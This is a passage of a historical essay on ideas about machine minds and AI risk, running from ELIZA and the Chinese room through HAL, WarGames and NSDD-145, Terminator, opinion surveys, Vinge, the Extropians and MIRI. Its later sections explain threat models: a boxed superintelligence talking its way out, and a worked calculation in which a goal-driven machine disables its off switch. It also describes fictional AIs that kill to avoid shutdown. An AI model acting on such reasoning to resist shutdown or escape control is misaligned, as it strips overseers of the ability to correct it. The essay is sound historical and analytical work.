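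John McCarthy reviewed the book the same year and called it moralistic and incoherent. He argued that using a computer as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, but that nobody knew how to write a program that would. Their main disagreement was about whether a cure was enough, since Weizenbaum thought a patient who confides in a machine has lost something even if he feels better. Neither position depends on whether the machine is conscious, although Weizenbaum's would be harder to defend if it were.

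Shrager points out that Weizenbaum was already scornful of AI in 1962, before he created ELIZA, though people often say that ELIZA's users turned him against it. In a trade-magazine article that year about a program that played the board game gomoku, he proposed measuring the success of an AI program's author by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. By 1976 he had added a moral objection to his earlier complaint that AI relied on trickery.

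### The ELIZA effect

The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program justifies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the term in the 1990s. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "Thank you", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

Turing had noticed the same tendency before it had a name. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing said that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". He wrote that whether people regard an object as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the object. Someone who has worked out the rules it follows will feel little temptation to see intelligence in it.

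Gonçalves also argues that Weizenbaum changed how people understood the Turing test. Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse, and he considered it cheating to build one specially to give the right performance. After ELIZA, people increasingly saw the test as a measure of whether a program could trick a judge. In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began an annual contest of this kind, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three. Marvin Minsky begged Loebner to end his "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". A review of Simone Natale's book *Deceitful Media* (2021) summarises a more favourable view, that the contest measured little progress in AI but revealed a good deal about when people credit machines with intelligence.

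A machine deceiving a judge became a familiar story that newspapers could cover every year. The story kept public attention on whether a program could pass for human rather than on Jefferson's question of whether it felt anything.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle revived Jefferson's objection in a more memorable form. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the characters by shape and passes out others as the rules direct. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also only handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

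Searle mainly targeted programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories, but he wrote that his argument applied equally to ELIZA. Weizenbaum had made a similar point in 1966, saying that his program, seen in the coldest light, was only a translating processor.

The best-known reply, which Searle discussed in the same article, is the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper he writes on. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that this begs the question, because the memorised rules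 might amount to a second mind that shares the man's brain but whose thoughts he can't access.

Philosophers have never settled whether a program could understand. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that giving the right answers doesn't prove understanding, and ELIZA had already given people a practical reason to accept that. The thought experiment is less convincing as a proof that no program could ever understand, because it relies on what the man in the room would notice, and a rulebook that could answer any question in Chinese would be unlike any book people have used.

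Searle's Chinese room argument reached far more people than most philosophy does. He presented it in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 1984 and in *Scientific American* in 1990, where the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued against him in the same issue. He also introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI". *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) defines strong AI as general intelligence at or above the human level, as many people now do. Searle used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In his sense, a machine could outperform people at everything, and even take control of the world, without being strong AI.

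### Engineers who wanted a conscious machine

A few researchers tried to build what Searle said was impossible. Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, argued in *Impossible Minds* (1996) that consciousness arises from the activity of networks of nerve cells, and that engineers could investigate it with artificial networks such as his own, Magnus. In 2003 he and Barry Dunmall proposed that a minimally conscious system must be able to represent a world outside itself, imagine, pay attention, plan, and use emotions to help choose between plans.

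Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, designed IDA, a program that negotiated new postings with American sailors by email. He based it on a psychological theory in which the brain makes selected information available to all its parts at once. Franklin said IDA was conscious in the functional sense, meaning that it did some of what consciousness does in people, but he did not claim that it had experiences. In Britain, Owen Holland won a public grant of about half a million pounds in 2004 to build a robot with an internal model of itself.

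These aims were more modest than the phrase "conscious machine" suggests, and sceptics could accept most of the results. A program can have all five of Aleksander's abilities, defined in engineering terms, without settling whether it feels anything. The field was also tiny. Its specialist journal, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, lasted from 2009 to 2014 and reappeared under another name in 2020. Aleksander wrote for general readers and the science press ran occasional features, though nobody seems to have counted the coverage. None of these systems became nearly as famous as ELIZA.

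In 2021, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in the revived journal for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states it experiences as bad, and can't recognise the model as a model, so it can't help experiencing the bad states as its own. Nobody knows whether or when a machine will meet these conditions. If one did, people could copy it without limit and might create an enormous amount of suffering before they noticed.

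Metzinger was concerned for the machines, and he did not need to assume that they would ever threaten anyone. His proposal is hard to apply because there is no accepted test for consciousness, and so no clear way to decide which projects "knowingly" risk it. Regulators might ban much of AI research or none of it, depending on how strict they were. The proposal also would not persuade anyone who agrees with Jefferson that minds require living bodies. Even so, the possible harm is large and the benefits of a conscious machine are unclear, which is a fair argument for not building one on purpose. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion three years later in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*.

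### A much smaller debate

Fictional machines with feelings have reached huge audiences, but until the LaMDA affair of 2022, mostly philosophers and a few engineers debated whether real ones could suffer. Prominent scientists took up the debate over rogue AI from the 1950s, and by 2021 research institutes and wealthy donors supported it too. Metzinger complained that no political party or ethics committee was standing up for conscious AI. Fernandez and colleagues report that calls to prepare for conscious AI generally met with indifference or accusations of alarmism.

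In 2023, 140 researchers signed an open letter to ask for a more responsible approach to conscious AI, while more than 30,000 people signed another to ask laboratories to pause their most powerful systems. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much attention each issue received, and it overstates the gap because the second letter had famous signatories and appeared when ChatGPT was news everywhere. But professionals concerned about AI also gave little attention to machine suffering. Fernandez and colleagues note that a well-known 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks omitted it, and that the campaign group Pause AI put it last on its list.

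## HAL, WarGames and The Terminator: films and their effects

Far more people have encountered thinking machines in films than in arguments about ELIZA or the Chinese room. Later writing about dangerous machines repeatedly refers to three films: *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984). AI researchers advised the makers of *2001*, and a computer security expert, a hacker and an air force general advised the writers of *WarGames*. No scientist seems to have advised the makers of *The Terminator*, which has supplied the standard image for news about AI.

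### HAL and his advisers

Stanley Kubrick wrote *2001* with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who worked on a novel of the same title alongside the screenplay. In the film, HAL 9000, a computer with a gentle voice, runs a spaceship on a long voyage and kills four of the five crew members.

Kubrick wanted HAL to be plausible, and he consulted Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, among others. Minsky visited the set, and recalled in the 1990s that he and Kubrick had discussed how a computer of 2001 would look and whether it might talk, but that Kubrick had kept the plot from him. Good left less of a record of his advice. Kubrick did not use Good's best-known idea, the intelligence explosion, since HAL never designs a successor.

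The influence of Minsky and Good is clearest in Clarke's novel, where the two men show in the 1980s how to grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Clarke wrote that nobody would ever know precisely how such a brain worked. Arthur Samuel had made an exception for this kind of machine when he told Wiener that computers were harmless.

IBM also gave technical help. In August 1966 Kubrick wrote to a colleague asking whether the company knew that the story featured a psychotic computer, because he didn't want anyone there to feel swindled. The colleague replied that IBM didn't mind, provided nobody linked its name to the machine that failed.

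In the novel, HAL kills because his instructions conflict. Mission controllers have told him that the voyage's true purpose is to follow a signal from an alien object, and have ordered him to hide this from the two astronauts who are awake. But he was built to report the truth, and the strain of concealing it causes him to make mistakes. He wrongly predicts a fault in the antenna that links the ship to Earth. When controllers propose to disconnect him, he thinks he will die, because he has never slept and doesn't know that it's possible to wake up again. He decides to defend himself and finish the mission alone.

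As in Asimov's "Runaround", people make the original error by giving the machine incompatible orders, and HAL bears nobody a grudge. But in Clarke's explanation, HAL goes rogue partly because he is sentient, since he feels something like guilt and is afraid to die.

Kubrick left most of this out of the film. HAL tells the astronaut Dave Bowman that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise, and Bowman learns the purpose of the voyage from a recorded message only after he has shut HAL down. A viewer can conclude that the secret drove HAL mad, that he was protecting the mission, or that he was afraid. Kubrick gave another explanation in a 1969 interview, saying that HAL had an emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence that he was fallible. The deaths also had a practical purpose. Clarke noted in his diary in October 1965 that Kubrick had decided to leave Bowman as the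 only survivor, like Odysseus, so something in the plot had to kill the others.

The American public broadcaster KQED credits HAL with making an impression on the public where scientists had not. Its essay describes computers that want to take over the world as following within a couple of years, in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). D. F. Jones had published the novel behind *Colossus* in 1966, two years before *2001* was released, so the earlier film can't have supplied the plot, though its success may have helped *Colossus* find an audience. HAL also drew the roboticist Rodney Brooks to the field. He has written that the film made him want to build intelligent machines, despite HAL's murders.

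### The making of WarGames

In *WarGames*, teenager David Lightman sets his computer to dial telephone numbers in search of a games company. He reaches a military computer instead and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The Air Force has given the computer control of its missiles because too many officers refused to launch during a drill. The computer keeps playing to win, convinces its commanders that a Soviet attack is under way and tries to launch the missiles for real. It stops only after simulating every possible war and finding no way to win. The computer has no malice, and the plot is close to Wiener's example of a machine that learns from war games and wins on points.

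Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, did a lot of research. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that he kept visiting the library of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, until he met Willis Ware, a computer scientist there. Ware told him that officers who called their systems invulnerable often left a way in so that they could work from home at the weekend. The main model for Lightman was David Scott Lewis, a young hacker who had dialled numbers at random himself.

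The writers also toured the headquarters of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, where General James Hartinger invited them for a drink. He liked their message that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. According to Lasker, Hartinger complained that the Defense Department was always trying to take humans out of the decision so it could move faster. Ware and Hartinger both wanted their warnings heard, and the film brought those warnings to a mass audience.

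### Reagan's film night and NSDD-145

Lasker's parents were old friends of Ronald and Nancy Reagan, and he arranged for the president to see the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the usual account, Reagan described the plot four days later to a White House meeting of officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a policy for protecting telecommunications and computers and gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and eavesdropping service.

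This account comes from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. He wrote that Reagan's question led to a series of memos, working groups and studies that ended in the directive. Others have repeated the account in a shorter form. The Modern War Institute at West Point, summarising a talk by Kaplan, wrote that Reagan saw the film and ordered his advisers to look into the threat, and that what he found led to NSDD-145.

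The first half of the story is fairly well supported. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched the film with the Reagans and confirms that the president later raised it with members of Congress. He remembers Nancy Reagan asking at Camp David whether it could really happen, so both Reagans may have asked the question.

The best evidence about the second half is a CIA routing note dated 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). A member of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the film night, to consider an NSA draft. The official who wrote the note told the CIA's deputy director that adding computers significantly changed the old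 directive's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film or a question from the president.

The timing fits Kaplan's account, because computers entered the policy that summer. But the group was revising an existing directive, and the NSA had its own reasons to include computers. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre at the agency in 1981, and on 15 August 1983, after years of drafting, the centre published criteria for judging whether a computer was secure. The agency also stood to gain much power. CIA staff objected in their *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* that the proposal covered even word processors, and asked whether a military agency could lawfully protect private companies' information.

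The CIA then persuaded the drafters to take computers back out of the directive (CIA, 1983). By February 1984 the NSA had produced another version, which, according to a CIA note, contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If everyone involved had understood that the president wanted computers in the directive because of *WarGames*, the CIA would probably have found it harder to remove them.

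Pressure also came from outside the agencies. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In April 1984, a House subcommittee published a report that stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security, according to testimony by GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

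Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specialises in technology and privacy, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings and called it a realistic picture of the threat when they wrote the first federal laws against hacking. The film's influence on those laws is therefore better documented than its influence on NSDD-145.

In the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), Reagan justified the new policy by citing advances in microelectronics and the security problems they created. It doesn't mention *WarGames*, but an official directive would be unlikely to cite a film, so the omission is weak evidence against the film's influence. Most likely, the film drew Reagan's attention to a problem the NSA was already working on, and it may have helped the agency get computers into a policy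 that was due for revision. A memo from June, July or August 1983 connecting Vessey's enquiry with the working group would be much stronger evidence of the film's influence than the order of events.

Even if Kaplan is right, the film changed policy on computer security, not rogue AI. The directive was meant to stop foreign spies, terrorists and criminals from getting into computers, and it did not address a computer that pursues the wrong goal, which is what nearly destroys the world in the film. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which he says the president had formed long before. Weinberg was a loyal member of Reagan's staff, so he is not a neutral witness, and he doesn't discuss computer security.

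### Skynet and the picture editors

James Cameron directed *The Terminator* and wrote it with Gale Anne Hurd. He has said that the idea came from a nightmare about a metal skeleton emerging from a fire. The writer Harlan Ellison complained that the film resembled his television work, and the film company settled with him and added an acknowledgement to the credits. Cameron rejected the complaint. Because the acknowledgement came out of a legal dispute, it is weaker evidence than usual that the film drew on Ellison's work.

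In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet was a network of defence computers that the military trusted to run everything. It "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not only those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies at home. This makes its attack an act of self-defence, like HAL's murders. The sequel is also a likely source of the popular belief that a machine becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes self-aware.

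Skynet has no body in these two films, so picture editors illustrate stories about AI with the robot it sends to kill people, a chrome skeleton with red eyes that readers recognise instantly. Nobody seems to have established when this practice began. By the late 2010s, according to Cave and colleagues, British tabloids frequently put the robot beside even "rather innocuous" AI news.

### Do films change what people believe?

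In a UK survey by Cave and colleagues, only 38.7% of respondents in the lower socioeconomic groups had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, against 47.1% in the higher groups. The result surprised the researchers. If those pictures had taught readers to expect an uprising, the lower groups should have known the story better, because they are more likely to read tabloids. This is a crude test, because the survey didn't ask which newspapers anyone read.

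The same respondents rarely mentioned killer robots from films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots, and 36 gave only a short expression of anxiety such as "scary" or "creepy". All the works of fiction they named were films or television series. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, came up most often, with six mentions. *The Terminator* came up twice. These counts are very small, but they suggest that audiences also remember machines they felt sorry for.

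*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2020) was a much larger survey that compared countries. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, questioned 10,005 people in July 2019. They asked what feelings came to mind on hearing the phrase "artificial intelligence" and sorted the answers into four groups. An answer could belong to more than one group, and about a third of the answers belonged to none.

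| Country | People surveyed | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,500 | 33% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Australia | 1,000 | 31% | 17% | 9% | 22% |
| France | 1,001 | 31% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| United States | 1,501 | 30% | 15% | 7% | 19% |
| Brazil | 1,503 | 21% | 23% | 14% | 34% |
| South Korea | 1,000 | 14% | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 1,000 | 11% | 25% | 11% | 19% |
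| India | 1,500 | 9% | 36% | 18% | 24% |

The samples came from online panels, which tend to over-represent city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria. Kelley and colleagues also warn that Indian panelists are known for giving answers they think researchers want, which may inflate the enthusiasm reported there.

Among people who had heard of AI, 40% said they had learned about it from films or television shows in the past year, slightly fewer than from social media (45%) or television reports (42%). Some respondents themselves linked films with fear of AI, including an American who asked whether nobody watched films, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". But the researchers put mentions of Skynet and the Terminator in the "futuristic" group, so the size of the "worrying" group doesn't measure Hollywood's influence.

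It is hard to show that films make people worry about AI. Someone who was already worried may have chosen to watch *The Terminator* for that reason, or something else, such as an interest in technology, may have led to both the viewing and the worry. There are also few non-viewers to compare with viewers. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, and those people probably differ from everyone else in other ways. Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. South Koreans watch Hollywood films too, yet they were less than half as likely as Canadians to give a worried answer. The researchers suggest that robots and automated homes have made AI familiar in South Korea, and they call for studies that directly measure the link between popular culture and feelings about AI.

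An experiment could test whether these films change people's views of AI, because participants wouldn't choose which film they watched. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or a thriller without machines, then question both groups some weeks later, after the immediate shock had worn off. But this would show only the effect of one more viewing on people who grew up with these stories, and it couldn't reproduce thirty years of headlines and sequels.

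### Astro Boy and the friendly Japanese robot

Japan is the usual example of a country whose stories taught people to like robots, although neither survey covered it. Its most famous fictional robot is Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952 and a television series that started in 1963. A scientist builds him as a copy of his dead son, then rejects the robot because he will not grow and sells him to a circus. A kinder professor rescues Astro Boy, who then protects people. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about AI as a friend, which fits the idea that such stories influence attitudes.

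The Astro Boy comic is less cheerful than its reputation. Humans in it enslave and abuse robots, and in a story from the mid-1960s a robot called the Blue Knight leads a revolt that Astro Boy joins. Tezuka later complained that readers saw the series as a celebration of science, when he had meant to show what happens if people pursue science without regard for nature and humanity.

The evidence about Japanese opinion is mixed as well. In 2007 the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries and found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and that the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online groups for owners of Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent those countries well. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial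 intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States and found that respondents overall leaned against AI weapons and mostly wanted regulation. This doesn't refute the idea that Japan is friendlier to robots, because someone can dislike robot weapons and still want a robot friend. But nobody has shown that Japanese people fear AI less because they grew up with Astro Boy, and any difference in fear between Japan and other countries may be small.

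### Misleading, or useful early?

Many AI researchers are tired of these films. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has complained that the *Terminator* films are "really not coherent" with how people build AI systems. Cave and colleagues worry that if people imagine AI as a robot with a gun, they will overlook software that treats some groups unfairly. Even the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, said the real risk "isn't malice but competence", meaning a very capable system could do great harm while pursuing goals that differ from ours.

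The objection that films portray AI as malicious is strong against *The Terminator* but weaker against *2001* and *WarGames*, whose computers do harm without malice. When *2001* came out in 1968, very few scientists had published anything about a machine that might resist being switched off, and the film showed one to millions of people. The philosopher Huw Price defends science fiction on similar grounds, arguing that this kind of imagination is likely to be extremely important for thinking about the range of possible futures. Turing and Wiener had already used fiction in this way.

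*WarGames* is the best example of fiction drawing attention to a neglected warning. Willis Ware had spent years telling the Defense Department that outsiders could break into its computers, and Bankston thinks the film did more to alert senior officials to the problem than Ware's direct warnings had. The film was less faithful to Hartinger's message, since at the end the computer works out for itself that nobody can win a nuclear war.

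## From online discussion groups to Superintelligence, 1993 to 2017

Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good published their ideas about dangerous machines, but neither founded an organisation to act on them. The people who eventually did so came from a small circle of 1990s technology enthusiasts, many of whom looked forward to superintelligent machines. By 2017, a bestselling book and several research institutes were devoted to their concerns, which had attracted tens of millions of dollars in funding.

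### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He used the word "singularity" for the point when technology produces minds greater than human ones, after which old ways of predicting events stop working. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, he dates his first printed piece on the subject to *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

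Ten years later, Vinge gave a fuller version at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

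Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He took the next step, in which intelligent machines design better ones, from Good, whom he quoted at length. But he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. Good hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, whereas Vinge wrote that it would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

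Vinge considered several safeguards and rejected them all. A ban would fail, he argued, because automation gives such an advantage that any country outlawing it would only ensure that someone else got it first. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested confining the machine and checking its results before using them. Vinge objected by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One of the masters' days would feel like about 2,700 years to the prisoner, who would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Built-in rules like Asimov's would fail too, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

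In his argument about the prisoner, Vinge didn't explain why a machine would want to get out, as a person would. He relied mostly on comparisons with how humans treat animals. He also wrote about computers that were "awake", which leaves it unclear whether he thought the danger came from the machine's abilities or from its having a mind.

He was less certain than his opening lines suggest. He thought the singularity might never happen, for instance if engineers couldn't manage the complexity of their own designs. He also suspected that connecting people more closely with computers would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an AI, and he wanted more research on that approach.

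### The Extropians

Vinge's most attentive readers included the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Their leader was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California. The Observer (1995) described them in a cover story as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology and move out to the stars.

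According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by a critic, the group's magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, and its email list was very active. The list mattered more for its members than for its size. In a comment published by the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalls that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky founded the first institute devoted to the subject. *A double feature on the Extropians* also names the economist Robin Hanson, and reports that a surprising amount of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk was already in the list's archive.

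In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's claims properly. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains part of the argument. Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He doubted that faster computers would produce an explosion of progress. He pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without brains getting any faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without speeding up progress much.

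Hal Finney, a programmer who later helped develop Bitcoin, replied that there might not yet be enough computing power to matter. He added that if it kept growing, the world's computers would have more computing power than all human brains combined within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double every two years, which would be extraordinary but perhaps still slower than Vinge had in mind.

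Vinge joined in. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all, because people would never get beyond the difficulties of software engineering. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

The members argued mostly about how fast change would come and whether anyone could understand it, and much less about how to prevent a disaster. Some of the older literature also circulated on the list, including a chapter of Butler's *Erewhon*.

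### Bill Joy's essay

The general public heard a much gloomier version from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned *Wired* readers that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil was cheerfully predicting that people would merge with machines.

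Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot or an engineered germ that can copy itself could spread out of anyone's control. He quoted a long passage about people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off, then revealed that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Butler had described the same gradual dependence in 1863. Joy proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

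Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote in a reply that July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns at the Aspen Institute and on CNN. Joy had little to gain commercially from frightening people about technology, since his company sold computers and he was asking his own profession to stop some of its work. But he did not start an organisation, and robots were only one of the three dangers he warned about.

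### From building AI to worrying about it

In the same year, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky was 20 and had taught himself instead of going to high school or university. The institute's original purpose was to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good.

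He soon changed his mind. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan for a machine that would remain benevolent as it improved itself. He later called the plan "horrible", and said he had thrown out about ten ideas before reaching it. Over the next few years the institute's purpose became preventing a disaster. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

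Bostrom took a more academic approach. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects, and gave a badly programmed superintelligence as one example. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the university affiliation gave the subject a respectability it had lacked on a mailing list.

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog sponsored by Bostrom's institute. Yudkowsky thought most people reasoned too badly about AI for a direct argument to work, so he posted almost daily for about two years on how to reason in general. In 2009 he moved these essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own. The network that grew up around the two sites is usually called the rationalist community. Hanson never accepted Yudkowsky's view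 that one machine might suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, and in 2008 they debated it at length on *Overcoming Bias*, ten years after their exchanges on the Extropian list.

The other important audience was effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many read LessWrong, and the argument about AI suited their way of thinking, in which even a small chance of preventing human extinction would outweigh almost any other good deed.

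### Why a machine needs no malice

Vinge had not explained why a machine would try to escape. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an answer in a paper on what he called basic AI drives, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. A highly intelligent machine may have almost any final goal, but nearly every goal is easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and harder if it is switched off. A capable machine that chooses whatever best serves its goal will therefore tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

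Suppose programmers want a machine to make people happy. They can't measure happiness directly, so they give the machine the goal of producing smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by telling jokes and doing chores. These make people happier, so every test goes well. A much more capable machine with the same goal has other options, such as fixing people's faces in a permanent grin. If its definition of a smile is loose enough, it could also cover the planet in tiny smiling faces.

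Now suppose the machine has an off switch. It predicts a million more smiles if it keeps running and none if it stops, and it estimates a one-in-five chance that someone will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 800,000 smiles. If disabling the switch takes effort that would otherwise have produced 1,000 smiles, it can expect 999,000 after disabling it. A machine that chooses the action with the most expected smiles will therefore disable the switch.

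The same calculation applies whether the goal is curing patients or making paperclips, an example Bostrom had used in 2003. The machine does not need to be conscious or afraid to resist being switched off, unlike HAL in *2001*, who resists being disconnected because he is afraid to die. Wiener had already warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too quickly for people to intervene. The new claim was that a machine pursuing almost any purpose would have a reason to stop people from intervening.

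In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that nearly all careful writing on the subject rejected the robot uprising shown in films and attributed the danger to indifference rather than malevolence.

The main objection is that such a clever machine would not have such a stupid goal. It came up on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser met three effective altruists to discuss MIRI's strategy. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited transcript.

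Yudkowsky brought up the example of the smiling faces. Steinhardt said such an AI would be extraordinarily dysfunctional. Amodei found the example strange because the machine would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place, and he asked why anyone would then give it such a brittle goal.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between happiness and a smiling face. The programmers would have misunderstood the machine, because after watching it behave well 10,000 times they assumed it had the goal they intended. He added that a machine can discover a false belief because "reality bites back" when a prediction fails, but a bad goal doesn't make any predictions fail, so the machine has no reason to correct it.

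This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings good values, but it doesn't show that the programmers would fail to notice the problem in time. Amodei thought that tools for inspecting the machine's internal state would expose a dangerous plan, so its owners could reject the plan and change the design. Yudkowsky thought the machine's concepts might be too alien for anyone to read, but conceded that if the whole problem turned out easier than he expected, such tools would be the reason. Nobody could settle the question in 2013 because it depended on how future machines would work.

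The visitors also doubted that a machine would relentlessly pursue a single goal. Steinhardt thought the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises one quantity, was a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky expected that even a jumble of rules of thumb might later turn itself into something like such an agent, but Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed. If they were right, the calculation about the off switch is correct but may apply to few real machines.

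Yudkowsky also posed the problem of designing a machine that pursues goals but has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a computer that automatically halts when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky objected that this constrained only the computer on which the mind was running, and the mind could build another one without the constraint. He said he didn't know how to solve the problem himself. Rewarding the machine for shutting down would not be enough, because too large a reward would give it a reason to get itself switched off at once.

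### The breakthrough of 2014 and 2015

At that meeting Muehlhauser mentioned he was starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Oxford University Press published the book in the summer of 2014. It opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant and go looking for an egg before working out how to tame one. Most of the rest is dense philosophy, but the book became a bestseller.

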